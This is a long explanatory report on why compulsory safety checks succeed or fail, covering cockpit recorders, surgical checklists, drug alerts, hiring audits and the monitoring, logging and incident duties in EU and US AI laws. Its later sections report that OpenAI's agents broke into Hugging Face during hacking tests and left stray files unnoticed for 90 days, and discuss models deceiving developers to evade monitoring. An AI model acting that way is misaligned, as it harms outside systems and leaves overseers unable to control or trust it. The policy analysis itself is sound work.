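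An alarm can also fail while switched on. TAIIB, Latvia's transport accident investigation bureau, examined a grounding near the Scottish islands of Jura and Islay in which the chief mate had evidently fallen asleep. He and the captain said the alarm had been in use, but apparently it either didn't work or was set incorrectly.

### Cockpit recordings lost after landing

A cockpit voice recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power, so crews cannot easily forget to start it. The recorders introduced in 1966 kept 30 minutes of sound, and US rules later required two hours. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest sound. A serious crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the last two hours. After a less serious event, the aircraft may land with its power still on, and the recorder then erases its recording of the event within two hours unless somebody stops it, usually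 by pulling a circuit breaker.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The crew did not pull the cockpit voice recorder's circuit breaker, although the airline's manual required crews to do so as soon as possible after an accident, once the aircraft was secure. Two days later, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the event "very chaotic" and said the maintenance team had reached the recorder at about the two-hour mark, according to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024).

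The times in the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) suggest that somebody stopped the recorder much later than that. The panel blew out just before 17:13, so a two-hour recorder would have erased the sound of it soon after 19:12. The surviving sound begins at 18:31, more than an hour after landing, which means a two-hour recorder would have run until about 20:31. The airline therefore had more than an hour and a half after landing to save the recording of the blowout, and missed the deadline by over an hour.

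The NTSB still had data from other recorders, including about 68 hours of flight data that covered the accident flight. But investigators could not use these data to explain why the captain and a flight attendant couldn't talk to each other over the interphone. Without the cockpit sound, they could not tell whether anything other than the noise had caused the problem, so they had less basis for recommending changes to equipment, procedures or training.

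The accident followed from a missing record at Boeing's factory. Workers had opened the panel to give access for a repair. Opening it required them to create a removal record listing the inspections needed after they closed the panel. Unlike the cockpit recorder, this record depended on a person to start it. Nobody created it or inspected the panel, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Boeing had known for at least ten years that workers had trouble complying with the instruction on removing parts.

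### From two hours to twenty-five

Alaska's recording was one of many lost to overwriting. The NTSB lists 22 of its investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by such losses, including ten into runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. The total does not give a failure rate, because the NTSB does not compare it with the number of recordings that airlines preserved.

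Regulators had long relied on airlines to preserve recordings voluntarily. In 2002 the NTSB asked the FAA to require procedures for stopping the recorder after an event. The FAA issued a notice in 2003 advising airlines to add the step to a checklist, and repeated the advice in later guidance, but did not make it compulsory. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the NTSB again recommended a requirement, this time covering ground staff as well as crews. The airline has since made dispatchers and maintenance managers share the responsibility with crews, who may be busy or shaken after an event.

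A checklist also helps only if somebody knows there is a recording worth preserving. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew preparing to land at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway and passed low over aircraft waiting there before climbing away. By the time the airline's managers learned how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the recording of it.

The NTSB therefore also wanted recorders to keep more sound, and in 2018 it asked for 25 hours. The UN's civil aviation agency and the European Union already required this for large new aircraft built from 2021. The US Congress adopted the requirement for airliners in May 2024. In February 2026 the FAA followed with a wider rule for new aircraft, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The table follows the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders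 (CVR)*, a notice to operators from August 2026. All the aircraft in the table's second and third rows already had to carry a recorder.

| Aircraft | When a 25-hour recorder becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| New airliners, including other large types designed for 30 or more passengers | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| New non-airline aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
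| New non-airline aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners, including other large types designed for 30 or more passengers | By 16 May 2030 |

Congress's requirement covers existing airliners as well as new ones, and it applies without further action by the FAA. A rule limited to new aircraft would not have covered Alaska's aircraft. Many airliners can still fly with two-hour recorders until 2030.

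The FAA left existing aircraft out of its own rule partly because of the cost. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, but replacing a recorder means buying a new unit for about $25,000. The FAA estimated that this would cost $582 million for 23,273 existing aircraft. The NTSB counted only about 13,500 aircraft, which at the same unit price would reduce the total to about $338 million.

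Pilots' unions objected for a different reason. They feared that employers or prosecutors would use the longer recordings against crews, and one union warned that pilots might speak less openly in the cockpit. This could weaken safety, since pilots depend on each other to point out mistakes. The FAA answered only part of the objection. It said that the law forbids it to use the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against pilots' licences, but that it has no control over what an airline does with its own recordings.

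Longer recording times should mean that fewer recordings are lost, but some could still be overwritten. An aircraft with its power on for 12 hours a day would overwrite an event after about two days, so somebody must still stop the recorder before then. Three of the NTSB's 22 cases involved delayed notification. Any effect on safety is indirect, because a recorder can only help to prevent later accidents. The FAA expects a benefit from better investigations, but it does not yet have evidence of a fall in accidents.

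### Carrying, operating and preserving

Rules can separately require that a vehicle carry a device, that the device be on, and that its output survive. Devices differ in how much each requirement depends on the crew.

| Device | Carrying it | Keeping it on | Preserving its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | Compulsory for US airlines since 1974 | Needs no regular action by the crew | Not needed for the warning to work |
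| Bridge watch alarm | Compulsory on new ships from 2011 and on older ones in stages | Compulsory at sea, but crews can often switch it off | Voyage recorders must capture the alarms if installed since December 2009 |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Compulsory on airliners | Starts when the aircraft has power | Depends on somebody stopping it before it overwrites the event |

Of the three, the terrain warning has the best safety record and depends least on the crew's willingness to keep using it. This does not prove that automatic operation explains the difference, because a terrain warning's benefit is also easier to measure than a recorder's. But the crew of the BBC Marmara switched off a working alarm that they had a clear duty to use, and a requirement to carry a better one would not have helped if they had switched that off too.

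An inspector needs different evidence for each obligation. She can see in port that a ship carries a watch alarm, but to find out whether the crew uses it at sea, she needs a record of the alarm's status over many voyages. The crew must not be able to write that record themselves, and it must not have been overwritten by the time she asks for it.

The online shop could fail in the same ways. Suppose it installs a logging system for its AI agent because a rule requires one, but a developer turns it off during the holiday sales because it slows the agent down. Or the system stays on but keeps only two days of records, and the first customer complains about the leak on the third day. In both cases the shop has the required system but no record of the deleted line. An inspector could test all three obligations by picking an ordinary change from a month ago, without warning, and asking for its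 log.

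## When do compulsory checks fail or do harm?

The crew of the BBC Marmara broke a clear rule when they switched off their watch alarm. Compulsory checks can also fail when people follow the rule, and in a few cases following it does harm. Studies of surgery, prescribing, factory inspections and public disclosure provide the best evidence for leaving some checks to people's judgment.

### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

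The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the theatre. They confirm, for example, who the patient is, which part of the body they are operating on, and that no needle or sponge is missing.

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals around the world in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists*, an article on how teams use the tool in practice, reports these as relative reductions of 47% and 36%.

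The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals during those months could explain part of the improvement. The results also varied widely. According to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% in the Philippines but from 12.4% to 8.0% in England.

### Required use in Ontario

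The Canadian province of Ontario adopted the checklist on a much larger scale. From July 2010 its health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and hospitals reported using one in nearly all operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

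| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | Ontario, 2014 study |
|---|---|---|
| Size before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8.5%, a fall that was not statistically significant. The data were consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the study does not show that the checklist was useless. If the fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. But an effect as large as the one in the 2009 study would have meant about 350 fewer deaths, and the Ontario results rule that out.

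### Whether the checklist or its adoption failed

Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical errors, argued in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study that the hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. A nurse can tick 19 boxes in a few seconds while the surgeon is doing something else, and the ministry would still count the checklist as used. Similarly, some of the pilots Berman watched recited their checklists from memory.

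Some of the researchers behind the 2009 study took a similar view. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues acknowledged that results across whole populations had been uneven, and argued that surgical teams must change their behaviour for the checklist to work. They designed a voluntary twelve-part programme to help teams do this and offered it to every South Carolina hospital that performed surgery.

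This explanation is hard to disprove if its supporters blame poor adoption every time a checklist fails to reduce deaths. A fairer test is whether patients do better when teams use the checklist more fully. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that use of a similar list at a Brazilian heart hospital was associated with 62% fewer deaths. But teams may have no time for a checklist when a patient is close to death, so the patients' condition could explain part of that association. A study of 45,591 patients at 426 European sites, included in the review of 25 studies, found no clear relationship between countries' patterns of checklist use and their death rates.

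Scotland is the best counterexample to Ontario, because it also introduced the checklist everywhere. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of more than five million hospital admissions, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Death rates fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so its other measures may explain part of the fall.

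Ontario's hospitals might also have had less to gain. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of 70,639 operations in Chile, suggests that a checklist helps most where the standard of care is not yet high. The 2009 English results and the Chilean results make this less convincing as a complete explanation. The Chilean hospital already had high standards for its country, and its patients still had almost 30% lower odds of dying after it adopted the checklist.

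None of these studies compares hospitals that had to use the checklist with similar ones that could choose, so they can't show that compulsion made it less effective. But they show that a ministry can get nearly complete reported compliance without any clear benefit to patients. Ontario could require hospitals to report using the checklist, but it had no comparable way to make surgeons listen when nurses raised concerns.

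### An alert that doctors could barely override

A hospital can limit a doctor's discretion further by building the check into its prescribing software. Strom and colleagues tried this in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). A hard stop blocks an order instead of only warning about it. Doctors could get past the alert in this study, but only with difficulty, so it was nearly a hard stop.

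The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two US academic hospitals to receive the alert or follow the hospitals' usual practice. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened in 111 of 194 cases (57%) with the alert and 20 of 148 (14%) without it.

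The alert changed prescribing far more than usual practice did. But it also delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin, and the trial ended early as a result. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes the delays as clinically important and says the patients needed immediate treatment.

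The main result was a count of orders, not of patients who bled, so it does not show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. That depends on how often the blocked orders were mistakes. Let p be the share of blocked orders that would have harmed the patient, H the harm that blocking such an order prevents, and D the harm of delaying an order that was right. If doctors cannot override the alert, it does more good than harm when

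pH > (1 − p)D, or equivalently p > D / (H + D)

If a delay is a tenth as harmful as a mistaken order, an alert that blocks drug orders is worthwhile when more than about 9% of the orders it blocks are mistakes. If the two are equally harmful, more than half must be mistakes. An alert that is worthwhile for a drug that can wait until tomorrow can therefore do more harm than good when a patient needs the drug within the hour.

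The formula also explains the case for letting doctors override an alert. A doctor may know that her patient has a dangerous infection and can't take another antibiotic. Software that blocks the drug combination for everyone takes no account of this, but a doctor can weigh a warning against what she knows, provided she reads it.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many unimportant alerts tend to stop paying attention to any alerts, which is called alert fatigue. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that the number of alerts from prescribing systems can lead doctors to override important ones as well as trivial ones.

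Suppose a doctor has time to properly consider 40 alerts a day. Her hospital's software produces 40, of which four are important, and she catches all four. The hospital then makes 60 more alerts compulsory, one of which is important. She still has time for only 40, and she cannot tell in advance which ones matter. On average she now catches two of the five important alerts, half as many as before.

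Each new alert may look worthwhile on its own, because whoever adds it sees the danger it is meant to prevent but not the attention it takes from other alerts. A hospital that has had an accident with one pair of drugs has an obvious reason to add an alert for that pair, but seldom has as obvious a reason to remove it later.

Alert fatigue does not cancel out the benefits of alerts in general. In the review of 69 studies, almost all found that alerts improved prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health found a benefit. In one exception, infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. But a study of a single alert will usually miss its effect on the attention doctors pay to other alerts, so the harm from having too many is easy to underestimate.

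Removing alerts that are usually wrong is a better remedy than making alerts harder to override, which does not make them more accurate. Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021), in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied past patients taking warfarin-type drugs to develop a way to filter alerts automatically. A hospital that filters alerts gives up some coverage on purpose, hoping that doctors will take the remaining alerts seriously.

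People can also stop taking alerts about AI agents seriously when most turn out to be false alarms. If OpenAI had required staff to investigate every port sweep during its hacking tests, they would probably have checked many harmless ones before the one that mattered, in June 2026.

### Factory inspections in Gujarat

Compulsory checks can also use up effort that people would have directed better themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The rules set a minimum number of inspections for each factory, but the regulator often did fewer and chose for itself which factories to inspect.

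The researchers randomly selected some factories and doubled their inspection rate, raising it to the prescribed minimum. They assigned the extra visits at random among these factories, so inspectors could not reserve the visits for factories they suspected.

The experiment increased the regulator's activity by the usual measures. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the selected factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters among them or to impose costly penalties, and the factories' compliance with the limits rose only slightly.

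The regulator's own choices explain much of this. It visited half of the factories less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues modelled how the regulator and factories behaved, using data on 10,000 interactions between them, and estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator mostly reserved its expensive penalties for extreme polluters. A random visit was more likely to find a factory moderately over the limit, whose owner was unlikely to face such a penalty.

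Suppose a regulator can carry out 300 inspections a year, and each one cuts pollution by three tonnes if the regulator chooses the site, but by one tonne if the site is picked at random. If the regulator chooses every site, it cuts pollution by 900 tonnes. If a rule requires half the inspections to be random, it cuts pollution by 600 tonnes. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the regulator would first give up the visits it thought least promising. In Gujarat the researchers added inspections instead of replacing any, so their experiment did not cause this kind of loss.

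The result is strong evidence for discretion, but it depends on two features of the regulator. The regulator concentrated on factories it thought were dangerous, as it must for discretion to beat uniform checking. It also punished mainly the worst offenders, so visiting other factories achieved little. A regulator that fined moderate polluters too might get much more out of random inspections. Johnson and colleagues found that random inspections prevented injuries at US workplaces.

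Discretion also worked well in Gujarat, although Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted. They concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A compulsory meter on every chimney might therefore make the inspectors' discretion more useful by giving them better reasons for choosing which factories to inspect.

### New York's hiring audits

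Some rules fail because the people they bind can decide that the rules don't apply to them. An example is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human decisions on hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have it audited for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish the results.

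*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law mostly leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city's guidance also says that employers need not act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer could publish an audit showing that its software rejects women twice as often as men and keep using the software without breaking this law.

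Employers also decide whether the law covers them. A company whose software ranks 1,000 applicants can say that a manager makes the final choice and that the ranking does not "substantially" assist her. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion unfettered and notes that employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 of them, or under 5%. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell these cases from a violation.

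In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The agency struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post audits, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

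*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, from an IT services company with an interest in selling compliance help, reports the Comptroller's findings on the agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls about the law reached the right place. The agency had received two complaints in two years.

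Two complaints are weak evidence that employers were complying. A regulator that waits for complaints will mostly hear about violations that victims can see, and job applicants are often unaware that software has screened them. By comparison, the agency received 2,494 complaints under worker protection laws in 2025, according to DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics*. Workers can tell when they have been denied time off or a predictable schedule.

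Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects the agency to act more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and with more money and staff. The warning covers the agency's work in general, and it is unclear how much of this effort will go into the hiring law.

In December 2025 New York State gave employers more reason to care about audit results by expressly recognising claims against practices that have a discriminatory effect, intended or not. An employer that ignores a bad audit now risks a lawsuit, even though the city does not require it to act. According to the National Law Review's analysis, using such software without an audit also carries a legal risk. But a published audit gives potential claimants evidence, so employers may have more reason to decide that the city's law does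 not cover them.

### The UK's transparency records

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published in November 2021, is a template in which public bodies explain how and why they use software to make or support decisions. Using it was voluntary at first, but the government later required central government bodies to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly.

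| Date | Records published | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| January 2025 | 33 | LBC |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| December 2026 | At least 150 | UK government |

The voluntary scheme produced seven records in more than two years, and only 8 of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied with the standard, Computer Weekly reports. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become compulsory. Between March 2024 and December 2026, public bodies added an average of more than four records a month, compared with about one every four months before.

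Most of the records came some time after the announcement. The count had reached 33 by January 2025, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. Two months later the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, called progress slow and said that too few departments were reporting (*Use of AI in government*, 2025). One reason may be that the UK government did not publish its detailed rules on which bodies and tools were covered until December 2024 (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, 2024).

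Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, told the Open Government Partnership that teams may agree in a meeting but not send in their records straight away. Her team therefore drew up a plan for working with them. Officials made the standard mandatory in phases and asked each organisation to list all its relevant tools before writing the records (Government Digital Service, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous twelve months.

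The government could measure its progress against the lists. It promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government did so. This is a much stronger result than New York's, though government departments answer to ministers and have less reason to hide their software than private employers do.

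The deadline, however, applied to departments but not to the many public bodies attached to them, and departments drew up their own lists. If a department overlooked a tool or decided that its influence was not "significant", the tool could be missing from the records while the department appeared fully compliant. The weakness seen in New York remains, but an official can at least ask to see the list and question what is missing.

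The number of records is also a poor measure of how many important decisions they cover. In the UK government's official repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, a record for software that estimates prisoners' risk of violence adds as much to the total as one for the search engine on the government's website or a calculator for interest on overdue invoices. According to the Government Digital Service's timeline, *Working in the open*, officials assessed in March 2026 whether the records increased public understanding and trust, but the timeline does not give the results.

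Australia has had trouble getting agencies to disclose automated decision-making, even where they have legal duties to inform the public. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that a review of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions found only four that disclosed doing so. The review could not identify most of the others as using automation at all. As in New York, a missing disclosure could mean that an agency did not use the software or that it had not told anyone.

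### Conditions in which compulsion fails

These cases share four conditions with many proposals for checking AI systems. Each condition requires different evidence to detect, and a compliance rate alone would not show any of them.

| Condition | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| People can perform the act without its substance | Ticking the surgical checklist | Observers' notes from a random sample of operations |
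| The alarm is usually wrong | Trivial drug alerts | The share of alerts that were correct, and how often people overrode those |
| The rule displaces better-aimed effort | Random inspections under a fixed budget | Serious violations found per compulsory visit and per chosen visit |
| Those with the duty decide whether it applies | New York's hiring audits | A list of covered organisations that somebody else has compiled |

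Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. New York could remove employers' discretion by requiring an audit of all software used in hiring, but the city would then receive audits of calendar apps and spelling checkers, and its staff would have less time to review the software that rejects applicants. A hospital could require doctors to write a reason for every override, which would leave better evidence than a click, but if most alerts were still wrong, doctors would soon paste in the same reason each time.

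The online shop faces a similar choice if it makes its monitor block every change to the login code until a developer approves it. On most nights a delay matters little, so the block is worth having to prevent leaks, even if most of the changes are harmless. But suppose criminals find a flaw in the login page at two in the morning and begin copying customers' data. The agent writes a correct repair within minutes, but the block delays it until a developer wakes up. Unless the shop has a developer on call who can approve urgent repairs, the compulsory check would prolong the leak.

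## What do AI laws require to be monitored, tested and logged?

New York City's hiring law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. Broader AI laws define more clearly whom they cover but leave companies other choices. The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to keep logs and allow human oversight, though most of these duties start only in December 2027 or later. California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety policy. None of these laws sets the share of an AI agent's work that a company must monitor.

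### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, which already have EU safety rules.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for Annex I systems start on 2 August 2028. The Act covers most systems sold before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that releases its software in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore avoid these duties for years.

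Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the customer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

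| Article | Who must act | What they must do | What they may still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | Which events to log, in most systems |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Which oversight measures suit the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Whether anyone reads them |
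| 26 | Customer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, follow the provider's instructions on monitoring, and assign trained people with authority to oversee the system | How much time those people spend on each decision |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale | Which data to analyse and how often, within a written plan |

Providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring software, assess their own compliance before sale. National authorities can inspect the systems afterwards and ask for documents and logs.

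### A hiring system and its customer

Suppose the online shop buys new hiring software in 2028, and 1,000 people apply to work in its warehouse. The software runs on the provider's servers, scores each applicant and gives the shop's recruiter a ranked list.

The Act lets a provider argue that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it only prepares a decision for a person to make. But this exception does not apply to systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling. The provider therefore couldn't avoid the duties by arguing that the recruiter makes the final choice.

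| Record | The provider | The shop | Must anyone read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Keeps those on its servers for at least six months | Keeps any that it controls for at least six months | Not merely because the law requires them |
| Technical documentation | Keeps it for ten years | Receives instructions for use | Authorities may ask for it |
| Performance data | Analyses it under its monitoring plan | Monitors the software as the instructions describe | Yes, but the Act sets no frequency |
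| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities | Informs the provider and the authorities | Yes, the authorities receive the reports |

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each output and the circumstances in which the system produced it, and giving each training dataset an identifier. With these records, an investigator could trace a suspicious output back to the system's training data.

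Suppose the software ranks women below equally qualified men. The logs contain evidence of this from the first day, but neither company has to look for it unless the provider's monitoring plan or its instructions to the shop require comparing the rankings of men and women. If the instructions only require the shop to watch for error messages, the shop can follow them and miss the problem. The provider therefore influences how closely its customers monitor its product, and burdensome instructions could reduce its sales. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and that guidance could make weak plans harder to defend.

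If a rejected applicant complains in the eighth month, the logs may already be gone, because the provider may lawfully delete them after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer. A cockpit voice recorder keeps only two hours of audio, but a pilot knows at once when something has gone wrong. An applicant may not learn until much later, if ever, that software ranked her.

The logs may also fail to show whether anyone oversaw the software. If the recruiter has one eight-hour day to review 1,000 applications, she can spend an average of less than 30 seconds on each. A log of scores and times would look the same whether she read every application or none. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of this kind are insufficient because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight rather than from a single output. It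 proposes also recording how people and the system work together. Even recording how long the recruiter had each application open would help, although she could open one without reading it.

### The EU's rules for powerful models

The Act's duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must:

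- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and attack

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum number of tests or days of testing, so it would not automatically rule out a single week of safety testing, which is what OpenAI reportedly gave GPT-4o in 2024. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice or in some other way.

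The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The July amendment expanded the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to rely on the company's account, so it is in a much stronger position than an outside evaluator who must negotiate for access.

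The Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the model reaches the market, so Article 55 may not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Three American state laws

US state laws deal with internal use more directly. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover "frontier" models, which took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

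| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the safety policy and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state | Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state |
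| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The law sets the content of some of these duties. For example, a developer that releases a new model must publish the model's intended uses and, if the developer is large, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also report certain incidents by a deadline.

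The content of the central duty is much less fixed. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy, known in the law as a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, lists ten subjects for the policy, including outside assessments, security and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, but the developer decides what to say about each one. The RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same subjects and requires more detail.

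A large developer can be fined for breaking its own policy, which gives it a reason to promise less. For example, a developer that promises to monitor all of its agents' work and monitors 95% has broken its policy, while one that promises to monitor "where appropriate" and monitors 40% has probably complied.

All three laws also allow a developer to rewrite its policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore remove a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, but critics would at least see the change and the reason given for it.

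### Risks inside the company

Large developers must send the states confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that late changes to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

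Because the summaries are confidential, companies don't have to publish their weak points and may write more frankly. But a summary covers only what the developer chose to assess. If a developer has never measured how much of its research agents' work it monitors, officials won't find that figure in its summary.

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company may not have had to report the attack under that law. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

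- theft of or tampering with a model's trained parameters that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and there is no evidence that it caused a billion dollars in damage. The last of the four categories excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were taking a hacking test, but California could have replied that the test was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines but use the same four categories, so their laws would leave the same doubt about whether the attack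 had to be reported.

Reporting deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's starts when the developer determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. OpenAI's agents had been leaving stray files for 90 days before an alert exposed them. A reporting law can shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but a company that monitors less will discover fewer incidents to report.

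### Who checks the developers

In New York, DIGIT, a new office within the state's financial regulator, will receive the reports. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review developers' policies, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Unlike the Commission, DIGIT is not explicitly given the power to test models.

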